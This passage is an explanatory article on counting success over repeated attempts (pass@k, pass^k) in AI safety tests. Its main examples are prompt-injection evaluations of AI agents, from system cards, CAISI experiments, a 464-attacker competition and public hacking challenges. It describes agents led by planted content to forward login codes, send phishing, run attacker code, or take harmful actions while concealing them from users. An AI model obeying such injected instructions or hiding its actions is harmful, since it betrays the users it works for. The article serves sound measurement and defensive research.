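# From per-attempt success rates to the risk from repeated attempts in AI safety tests

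## Three ways to count success over several attempts

Developers and outside evaluators test the safety of an AI model by trying to make it misbehave. A tester might send a request that the model should refuse, or hide a malicious instruction in a web page that the model will read. A judge (a person, a program or another model) then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The main result is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that worked. But real attackers can often try again easily, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts works can be much higher than the chance that a single attempt does. A model can therefore meet a safety limit when the evaluator counts single attempts but exceed the same limit over runs of ten.

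The AI company Anthropic, for example, tested its model Claude Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios, described in the model's system card (July 2026), the safety report that accompanies a release. In each scenario the attacker had ten attempts at a prompt injection, an instruction that someone plants in content an AI agent will read while it works for somebody else. With the model reasoning before it acted and no extra safeguards around it, 3.70% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one of the ten succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%. If a company would deploy a model only when attackers succeed less than 5% of the time (an invented limit, not one Anthropic set), Opus 5 would pass if the company counted individual attempts but fail if it counted scenarios with at least one success in ten attempts. Customers get the model with safeguards, and with Anthropic's strongest safeguards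 on, no attack succeeded in any scenario.

The textbook formula for repeated attempts, applied to the 3.70% alone, gives a 31% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, nearly four times what Anthropic measured. An evaluator therefore has to choose the right quantity and also convert correctly between quantities.

### The three quantities

An attempt is one try at a goal, from the prompt to the judged outcome. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

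Pass@k (read "pass at k") is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p and no attempt affects another, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When the attempts are attacks, evaluators also call this the attack success rate at k, or ASR@k. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Under the same conditions,

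pass^k = p^k

With a single attempt the three quantities coincide. They separate quickly after that:

| Per-attempt rate p (k = 1) | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.999% | 0.1% | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

When successes are rare, pass@k at first grows almost in proportion to k, so ten attempts at a per-attempt success rate p of 1% give a 9.6% chance of at least one success. The growth then slows, and the chance is roughly 63% when k reaches 1/p. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of an attack that has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, while its per-attempt success rate stays at 1%.

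Some attackers need to succeed every time, but pass^k matters more often for the defender. A safeguard that stops each attempt with probability 1 − p stops all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which is one minus the attacker's pass@k. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts has a 36.6% chance of blocking 100 in a row, which leaves the attacker a 63.4% chance of getting through at least once. Unlike the two formulas, which require independent attempts, the relation between these probabilities holds even when attempts influence one another. They always add up to one because either the safeguard holds every time or the attacker gets through at least once.

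Published results often use "attack success rate" both for the share of attempts that worked and for the share of goals achieved in at least one attempt. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the second measure and stress that it yields a fraction of goals, not of responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this confusion to a clinical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison valid. They argue that what a test estimates depends on the threat model (who the attacker is, what counts as success, what resources they have) and on the rule for combining single results into one score. An evaluator therefore has to specify the target quantity, the number that will be compared with the threshold, before comparing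 anything.

### Where the measures came from

Both measures come from research on what AI systems can do, and safety testers borrowed them later. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) presented a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into working C++. It scored the system by "success rate at B", the fraction of programs the system got right within a budget of B trials. Each trial was one compilation plus a run on some public test cases. A budget of 100 trials raised the success rate from about 25% to 44.7%.

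These trials were far from independent. The system tried candidate programs in order of probability, never repeating one, and the improved versions used the compiler's error messages to steer away from the faulty line. The ancestor of pass@k was therefore a simple count of successes within a fixed budget of trials. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would have been wrong here because it assumes independent trials.

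The version in use today comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. They gave the model 164 small programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any of its samples passed every unit test (a short automatic check of the code). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Each sample was a new random draw from the same prompt, a method safety testers call resampling.

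Chen and colleagues also found that the best settings depend on k. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and for one of their mid-sized models the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes the average sample worse but the samples more varied, which helps when only the best one counts. If a safety tester measures p at one temperature and the attacker can choose another, even a flawless conversion from p to the risk over k attempts applies only to the tester's temperature.

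Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k three years later in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents. AI agents handled returns, exchanges and flight changes for simulated customers, and the researchers checked whether the shop's or airline's database ended up in the one correct state. They wanted to measure consistency, because an agent that gets only half of its refunds right is of little use to a retailer. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight tries, was only about 25%.

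### Estimating pass@k from a finite test

Because p isn't known exactly, an evaluator runs a task n times, counts c successes, and estimates pass@k from those counts. Chen and colleagues showed that replacing p with c/n in the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. They proposed a different estimator that uses the attempts directly, without first estimating p.

Pick k of the n attempts at random, without putting any back. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) possible groups, and C(n − c, k) of them contain nothing but failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

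1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Each of those groups is a fair sample of k attempts, so it contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected fraction of groups that contain only failures is therefore also (1 − p)^k. This makes the estimator "unbiased", meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test approaches the true pass@k.

Suppose 2 of 20 attempts succeed and we want to estimate pass@10. There are C(20, 10) = 184,756 ways to choose ten of the twenty attempts, and C(18, 10) = 43,758 of those choices contain neither success. The ratio is 0.237, so the estimate of pass@10 is 76.3%. A quicker way to calculate the ratio is as the chance that both successes are among the ten attempts not chosen, which is 10/20 × 9/19. The shortcut, with c/n = 10%, gives 1 − 0.9^10 = 65.1%.

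The shortcut gives too low an answer on average because 1 − (1 − p)^k climbs steeply and then flattens as p rises. If a test has too few successes by chance, the estimate falls more than it would rise with an equal excess. Suppose the true rate is 10%, which makes the true pass@10 65%. Over many tests of 20 attempts each, the shortcut averages about 57%. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. When the attempts are attacks, an underestimate is the worse error because it makes the attacker look weaker than they are.

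The estimator requires n to be at least k. With 20 attempts there are no groups of 50 to average over, so C(20, 50) is zero and the fraction is undefined. When n equals k there is only one group, and the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues describe that version as high in variance, and they took 200 samples per problem to report k up to 100. Estimating success for k greater than n requires a model of how success rates vary between tasks, such as the beta-binomial model. A task with no successes gets an estimate of zero at every k up to n, although its true rate may not be zero. The number of trials needed to learn something useful about such a task is a matter for the analysis plan.

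Yao and colleagues give the matching estimator for pass^k, C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is the share of groups that contain only successes. This estimator has the same requirement.

### Two assumptions behind the simple formula

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds if attempts are independent and all share one fixed p. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that attempts at each problem in a test set are independent and have the same success probability, which can differ between problems. They list cases this excludes, such as models that reflect on their earlier failures, code repair that uses error messages, and attackers who rewrite a prompt after seeing the last refusal. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar warning with their 1% illustration.

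An adaptive attacker, who adjusts each attempt based on earlier results, will usually succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p rises as the attacker learns. Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the defender. If a model's settings make it return the same output every time, repeating an attempt a hundred times is no more likely to succeed than trying it once. Anthropic also points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, and p falls to zero once the attacker loses the account.

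The assumption of one fixed p is easier to overlook because it can fail even when the attempts are independent. In a test with ten tasks, an attack might work half the time on one task and never on the other nine. The per-attempt success rate pooled over all tasks is then 5%, so the formula gives a pass@10 of 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. But the actual pass@10 is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%, on the one vulnerable task and zero on the rest, which averages to 10%. At 100 attempts, the pooled formula gives 99.4%, while the true average is still 10%.

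The remedy is to calculate pass@k for each task from that task's own rate and then average the results, which is how Kazdan and colleagues define pass@k for a set of problems. Even then, the average may not be the number that matters. The figures below all describe the same ten tasks and ten attempts.

| What the attacker does | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Goes for the weakest task every time | 99.9% |
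| Tries each task once | 50% |
| Picks a task at random before each attempt | 40% |
| Has one particular task to achieve, equally likely to be any of the ten | 10% |

So the pooled 40% is correct for an attacker who picks a task at random for each attempt. Probably few attackers do this. Someone who only needs to succeed on one task, no matter which, will settle on the weak one, and the pooled figure is far too low for that attacker.

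Differences of this kind, known as heterogeneity, explain the odd result for Opus 5. Its 3.70% represents about 48 successes in 1,290 attempts, all in 11 scenarios. More than 40% of attempts in those scenarios succeeded, and none did in the other 118. A companion test of computer use is even closer to the ten-task example. Anthropic's attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. Every success came from a single scenario, so the measured rate of success within 200 attempts was 1 in 14, or about 7%, whereas the pooled formula would give 66%. Roughly 7.5% of attempts in that scenario succeeded. If those attempts were independent, an attacker who found the scenario would have a better than even chance of success within ten attempts.

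The mismatch tends to grow with k. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against that earlier model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the simple formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, so checking it only at ten might not have revealed the problem.

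Pooling has the opposite effect on pass^k, making it look too low. If GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of success on every retail task in τ-bench, it would complete a task eight times in a row about 2% of the time. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, presumably because there were some tasks the agent almost never failed. When attempts within each task are independent and success rates differ between tasks, a pooled rate always overstates the average pass@k and understates the average pass^k.

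An evaluator also can't tell from the pooled rate how much success rates vary between prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses to 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. Two configurations with the same per-attempt success rate can therefore have different success rates over a hundred attempts.

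### Does pass@k flatter the system under test?

Many engineers distrust pass@k, with good reason. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026), Marc Brooker, who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, calls the measure "exponentially forgiving". If success means rolling one chosen number on a twenty-sided die, pass@25 is 72% and pass@100 is 99.4%, even though each roll has only a 5% chance of success. People who use an agent that succeeds once in ten tries consider it junk. They also tend to string together several steps that must all work, so Brooker prefers pass^k and thinks pass@k should be used rarely and justified each time.

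This seems right as a complaint about how companies advertise agents, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who needs only one success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where people depend on consistency. Brooker's preference also leads to the attacker's pass@k when the system under test is a safeguard. The safeguard has to hold every time, so the relevant measure is its pass^k, which equals one minus the attacker's pass@k.

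Brooker also allows exceptions for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no humans in the loop. Many attacks fit that description. A script can send the attempts, and the attacker knows that one has worked when the stolen file arrives. When the attacker can't tell which attempt worked, pass@k overstates the danger. Chen and colleagues note that the measure amounts to letting an all-knowing judge pick the best of k samples. In their results, an improved version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems when they used unit tests to pick from 100 samples, but only 44.5% when they picked the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability. Similarly, an attacker who asks for a dangerous procedure and receives a hundred different answers, one of them correct, may not be able to tell which one it is.

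The evaluator's judge also makes errors, and these accumulate by the same formula. If a judge mistakes 1 in 100 failed attacks for a success, it would report at least one success in 63% of runs of 100 attempts, even against a model that resists every attack. Nguyen and colleagues warn that selecting among many responses can amplify false positives in this way, and recommend validating the whole selection procedure rather than the judge's individual verdicts.

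Part of Brooker's complaint still holds. A large enough k can make almost any agent look good and almost any safeguard look bad. An attack that works on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 10,000 attempts. A pass@k figure therefore means little until the evaluator explains why an attacker would have k attempts. The number of attempts an attacker has, or the money that pays for them, is the attempt budget.

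The evaluator also has to count real attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fed the combinatorial estimator with the unit tests of a single submission, so that n became the number of tests and c the number that passed. One program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of its 5 tests gets 1.000, although each is a single failed attempt. The paper presents this as current practice in benchmarks for coding agents, but the faulty code it shows is from its own framework, CodeBench, and most of its data is synthetic, so it's unclear how common the mistake is. The same mistake would be easy to make in a safety test. A long conversation in which an attacker pushes a model through twenty messages towards a single goal is one attempt, and an evaluator who enters it as twenty will get a number that doesn't describe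 any attacker's chance of success.

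## Repeated prompt-injection attacks on AI agents

An attacker can plant a prompt injection in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. The injection can work because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside data as one input, with no firm boundary between instructions and data.

Sending another email or putting up another web page is easy and cheap, so many attackers could try again. How much retrying helps them depends on what changes between tries.

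### Twenty-five tries with the same attack

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a small experiment on repeated attacks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). The experiment used AgentDojo, a public test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each AgentDojo scenario, an agent with simulated tools encounters an injection while working on an ordinary request. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI's agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models in AgentDojo's own results.

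CAISI tested five attacker tasks of widely varying harm. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The others were running a malicious program, forwarding a two-factor login code, sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and an extortion attack that involved stealing and deleting the user's largest files. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. These attempts were resamples, meaning the injection stayed the same and only the model's random output changed.

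If every case had shared the 57% rate, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, and CAISI should have seen at least one success in practically 100% of cases. Fresh outputs from the same prompt don't influence one another, so dependence between attempts is an unlikely explanation. That leaves heterogeneity, meaning that some cases must have had success rates far below 57%.

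Both numbers would result if the attack worked 71% of the time in four-fifths of the cases and never in the rest. The average success rate would then be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. Many other mixtures would fit too, but all of them need a sizeable group of cases that are very hard to attack. In a case with a 5% success rate per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed 72% of the time. With a 1% rate, this would happen 22% of the time. So most of the cases where all 25 attempts failed probably had rates of a few percent at most.

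CAISI also recommends looking at each task separately, partly because an average gives a stray email the same weight as a ransom demand. The malicious program succeeded often and had serious consequences. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would do more harm. Separate results matter more when attacks are repeated, because a 90% success rate has little room to rise, while an attack that succeeds 5% of the time can become likely to succeed at least once. Evaluators should therefore be most cautious about accepting a low single-attempt rate on the most harmful task.

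### A new attack instead of another try

The same publication also reports a result that didn't involve repeated attempts. AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack succeeded 11% of the time against the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI staff and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. When they tested these attacks on tasks they had held back, the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

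Testing on held-back tasks rules out attacks that work only on the examples used to develop them. The new attacks also did well in AgentDojo's other three settings (travel, banking and the chat tool Slack), so attackers may not need to know much about the agent they target.

The old attack would need about 15 attempts to reach 81% if it had an 11% chance in every case. It would need more if its success rate varied across cases as it did in CAISI's other experiment, and if it never worked in a fifth of the cases, it could not get past 80%. A test that reported pass@25 for the old attack might have looked thorough and still missed most of the danger, because the formula for repeated attempts takes the per-attempt success rate p as given, and the attackers here changed it.

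The 81% is also a rate for the finished attack, so it excludes the attempts made while developing it. A real attacker would have to go through that development once and could then use the attack on many targets. A test plan should therefore specify whether its attack budget covers development, use or both.

### Attempt counts in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic reports prompt-injection results at several attempt counts, which allows the same comparison for newer models. However, "attempt" means different things in different Anthropic tests, and one of the main tests changed in 2026.

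The Opus 4.5 figures quoted earlier (4.7%, 33.6% and 63% at one, ten and a hundred attempts) come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, run by the security company Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, Gray Swan collected the attacks from a competition among expert testers and kept those that worked against several models. Each attempt in ART therefore seems to be another ready-made attack from a pool, rather than a repeat of the same attack or one adapted after earlier attempts. Anthropic charted results for indirect injections alone and for a combined set that added direct attacks and jailbreaks, where success rates were higher. The figures that The Decoder reported could be from either set.

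They show how the effect of differences between targets grows over a long run. The rise to 33.6% over the first ten attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 4% per attempt. Of the targets that survived those ten, 44% fell during the next 90, or about 0.65% per attempt. This drop can occur without any change in the model, because the easy targets fall early and later attempts go to the hard ones that remain.

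For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker, also from Gray Swan, that refines its attacks. Against Opus 4.5 without its extended reasoning mode, the card gives a computer-use success rate of 0.71% for one attempt and 28.6% for 200. The 0.71% must be an average over many attempts, because one try in each of the test's scenarios couldn't produce a rate between zero and 7.1%. Anthropic's later card lists 14 scenarios, which fits the 28.6% figure (4 out of 14). In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the corresponding columns give the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. If an attacker improves as it goes, its average attempt is probably more likely to succeed than its first.

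With extended reasoning on, Opus 4.5 resisted all 200 attempts in every computer-use scenario. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.6, did much worse in a similar test three months later. VentureBeat reports from its system card that, with extended reasoning and no safeguards, attacks on graphical interfaces succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards reduced the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. If the graphical-interface test still had 14 scenarios, 78.6% means that attacks succeeded in 11 of them and failed in three, even after 200 attempts each. If every attempt in every scenario had the same 17.8% chance of success, attacks would almost certainly have succeeded in all 14.

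Anthropic had written in the Opus 4.5 card that it would develop stronger adaptive attacks because the existing ones no longer succeeded. A stronger attacker may well explain much of the jump from 0% to 78.6%, although the two results alone don't show how much came from a change in the model. In either case, the earlier 0% didn't guarantee that the next attacker would also fail.

#### The replacement of the benchmark

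With the release of Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting ART and began reporting Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Anthropic says its models had been at or near the best possible ART score for several releases, so the test could hardly distinguish them. This is a little hard to reconcile with the 63% for Opus 4.5 only seven months earlier. Later models may have improved quickly, or Anthropic may have meant only the indirect attacks. Anthropic also says the new benchmark has more varied and realistic scenarios, includes computer use through a graphical interface, and separates models better at low attempt counts.

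The IPI benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks (about 40 per scenario) that were selected because they worked across several models. Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker "finds a successful attack" within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. The wording suggests that each attempt is a different attack from the pool. The probability rose from 0.5% at one attempt to 5.5% at 15 for Opus 4.8, and from 0.2% to 2.0% for Opus 5.

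The table compares these and other reported figures with the prediction from one shared rate, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | about 100% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interfaces | 17.8% | 200 | about 100% | 78.6% |
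| Opus 5, coding, with reasoning | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The prediction is too high in every row. The gap in percentage points is smallest when successes are rare and attempts are few, because pass@k then grows almost in proportion to k whatever the mixture. The small gap for Opus 5 is partly due to rounding, since a true rate of 0.15% would also appear as 0.2% and would predict 2.2%. An evaluator who checked the formula on Opus 5 at 15 attempts might conclude that it worked well enough and apply it to 200 attempts, where the coding result shows it can be off by a factor of two.

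The Opus 5 figures are also based on very few successes. If Anthropic ran each of the 1,130 attacks once, 0.2% means two successful attacks, and the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 means about six. The improvement is probably real, because Opus 5 also did much better than Opus 4.8 in the coding, computer-use and browser tests. But so few successes provide little basis for estimating how the risk would grow beyond 15 attempts.

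Comparisons between developers also depend on the number of attempts. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were about 15 times as likely to succeed as attacks on Opus 5 with one attempt, going by the rounded figures, and ten times as likely with 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. This difference probably doesn't favour Claude. The choice of attacks could still favour one developer's models over another's.

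Success rates per attempt and per scenario can rank two versions of a model in opposite orders. In the computer-use test, 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded when it reasoned first and 6.21% when it didn't, but the attacker broke 7 of 14 scenarios with reasoning and 9 without it. Reasoning therefore looks less safe when measured by attempts but safer when measured by scenarios. Anthropic's probes, which inspect incoming content for injections, produced a similar conflict. With reasoning on, they cut the share of successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8. With only 14 scenarios, differences of one or two could easily be chance, so neither ordering deserves much confidence.

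#### What the attackers were allowed to do

The three main kinds of attacker in these cards used extra attempts differently. The IPI benchmark used attacks that existed before the test began. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, Gray Swan's Shade optimised its attacks against the test scenarios. In the coding test, Shade optimised its attacks against earlier models, and Anthropic then transferred the resulting attacker to Opus 5. The 200 coding attempts may therefore understate what Shade could do if it trained on Opus 5 itself. In the browser test of Opus 5, professional human testers supplied the attacks.

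The browser test changed in other ways between the two cards. For Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and Anthropic counted only attacks that the agent encountered. Including the others would have made an agent look secure when it had only failed to open the page containing the attack. For Opus 5, the attacker had ten attempts, and Anthropic chose environments where the agent always saw the attack.

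The two browser tests also used different judges. A smaller Claude model judged the earlier test, and Anthropic warned that it could count failed attacks as successes, though it missed hardly any real successes. Over 100 attempts, such false positives can add up to a large error in pass@k. In the later test, a program inside each environment checked the outcomes. A difference between the two results could therefore come from the model, the attacker, the number of attempts or the judge, so it is safest to compare Anthropic's figures within one card.

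The newer results on the IPI benchmark at least use the same scale. At 15 attempts, Sonnet 5 scored 5.9% and Mythos 5 scored 2.6%. In June 2026, Anthropic called the Mythos 5 result the best yet on Gray Swan's test, and Opus 5 improved on it in July.

### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the public competition behind the IPI benchmark. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, an overall success rate of 3.2% per attempt. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

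The formula suggests that at a 0.5% success rate per attempt, an attacker needs about 140 attempts for an even chance against Opus 4.5. But that rate averages over people of very different ability, and a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. For four of those families, a single person had contributed every example. The largest family succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Its inventor's chance of success on the next attempt was surely far above the average, and a beginner's was probably well below it.

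The average also combines different scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 over 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and attempts were spread evenly, about 80% of the scenarios should have had at least one successful attack. Only 13 of the 37 (35%) did. Some of this gap may come from an uneven spread of attempts, since participants could choose what to attack and probably returned to scenarios where they were making progress.

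The organisers' definition of an attempt matters just as much. Participants could try an attack, see how the agent responded, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The published rate counts every try, whether or not it was submitted. There were 67,634 submissions, so the success rate per submission was 12.8%, four times the rate per attempt. The rate per submission would suit an attacker who can test privately on a copy of the agent and use only the attacks that look promising, while the rate per attempt suits one whose every try reaches the real target.

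Dziemian and colleagues also removed exact duplicates, so the same text sent twenty times to the same model in the same scenario counts once. This is sensible for collecting different attacks, but it removes the repeated attempts with the same text that CAISI measured. Attacks that differ by a few words stay in the data, and their outcomes are hardly independent. Searches over many candidate attacks have the same problem.

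Someone who already has a working attack faces quite different odds. The researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again. Many failed the second time, even against the model they had originally beaten, but at least half of the attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked on the same model again. For someone who obtains an attack that broke Opus 4.5, roughly 50% is therefore a better starting estimate of the chance of success than 0.5%. This is an average, and some of those attacks may have succeeded by luck while others work nearly every time. The organisers ran each attack only once per model, so we can't tell from the data which are which.

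In most scenarios, an attack also counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave a final answer that didn't reveal it to the user. Opus 4.5 concealed the attack in only about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. That 2% is the more relevant rate for an attacker who wants money transferred and doesn't mind if the user finds out afterward.

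Other features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be outside it. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. For this reason, the researchers call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That is fair given the information attackers had, but the risk from one skilled person could still exceed the pooled percentage if that person made more attempts, found a better attack or had a longer exchange.

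One chart in the paper shows that, for every model, total successes rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated, so the overall success rate stayed about constant throughout the competition. This doesn't establish the simple formula, because a constant average over hundreds of people doesn't mean that each of them had that chance of success. The mix of newcomers, experts and people switching to easier scenarios can keep the overall rate steady while individual rates rise or fall.

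CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports as its first finding that every model was successfully attacked at least once. With this many attempts, that was almost inevitable. A model with a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing on each independent attempt would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 12,000 attempts. The differences between the models are more informative than the fact that they all failed at least once.

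### Two tests in which no attack succeeded

#### 720 attempts and then a different attack

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code was in auto mode, in which automatic checks replace the user's approval of each action. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

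If all 720 attempts were independent and had the same success rate, zero successes would put that rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But if scenarios differ as much as they did in the other tests, ten runs of one scenario add much less information than ten new scenarios. With no success in any of the 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be reliably vulnerable. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

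In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) puts its success rate at roughly 60 to 80% on a small sample, while Willison reports Rehberger's figure as 80%. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the rate is still far above anything the 720 earlier attempts would suggest.

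Rehberger's attack differed in kind from a planted command. It led the agent through a series of steps that each looked reasonable for the user's task and ended with the agent running the attacker's code. Running the old scenarios another thousand times wouldn't have revealed it. As with CAISI's jump from 11% to 81%, the attacker gained from a new idea, and repetition hardly mattered.

Heaton argues that the zero was probably genuine but shows only that this configuration resisted these 72 attacks. That seems right. Heaton also warns that a company that commissions a test chooses what gets tested, but this fits the case less well, because Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic. Independently chosen scenarios can still miss an attack that somebody designs later, after studying the defence.

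In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic says it tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval prompts, and that it matched or beat manual review on every measure. A product can meet that standard and still be vulnerable to a determined specialist. When Rehberger reported the attack, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature and not a security guarantee, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, part of an online guide to the product. For real protection, the company pointed to isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its network access. Testing whether auto mode can replace that isolation requires an adaptive attacker, however many runs the test includes.

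#### Six thousand emails to one assistant

The other test with no successful attacks was an informal public challenge. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an email assistant named Fiu, which ran on Opus 4.6 and had access to a file of secrets. Anyone could email Fiu to try to extract the secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked.

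The result would put the per-attempt success rate below about 0.05% if those 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, but they weren't, because Fiu at first processed the emails in batches. When the first few in a batch were obvious attacks, it became more cautious with the rest. It therefore treated a clever email in tenth place more cautiously than it would have in an ordinary inbox, so that email's failure is weaker evidence of how the agent normally behaves.

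Suppose, with invented numbers, that every batch had 20 emails and the agent was more cautious from the fourth onwards. Only 900 of the 6,000 emails would then have tested the agent in its normal state. Zero successes in 900 gives an upper limit of about 0.33%, more than six times the limit calculated from all 6,000. This dependence between attempts favours the defender, but an adaptive attacker who learns from each failure creates dependence that favours the attacker.

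Irarrázaval noticed the problem and changed the setup so that Fiu read each email in a fresh context. This removed the influence of the other emails in a batch, but Fiu's suspicion could have persisted through its memory, where it had written after about 500 emails that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. If Fiu could still read that note, a fresh context didn't make it expect normal mail again. An evaluator who wants independent attempts has to reset the memory as well as the conversation.

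The number of emails also overstates how hard any one person tried. Senders averaged about three each, although one sent 20 variations in four minutes. Processing all the emails cost Irarrázaval more than $500, or about eight cents each, while the senders paid almost nothing. To save money, Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply, although it could, and persuading it to do so was part of the challenge. Most attackers therefore got no feedback and couldn't tell whether they had come close. Irarrázaval thinks an attack over 20 emails back and forth would be more dangerous than 20 separate emails. Such an exchange would count as a single attempt at the goal, and the challenge hardly tested it.

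## Predicting success at 1,000 attempts from 100

Most of the tests described so far made between 10 and 200 attempts per scenario, but an attacker with a script can make thousands. The combinatorial estimator can't predict success beyond the number of attempts the evaluator made, so predicting success over more attempts requires a model of how success rates vary between tasks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present such a method, SABER, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

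That is a good result for a tenfold extrapolation, but it depends on an assumption about the hardest requests, and 100 attempts provide little evidence for checking that assumption.

### How success grew with attempts

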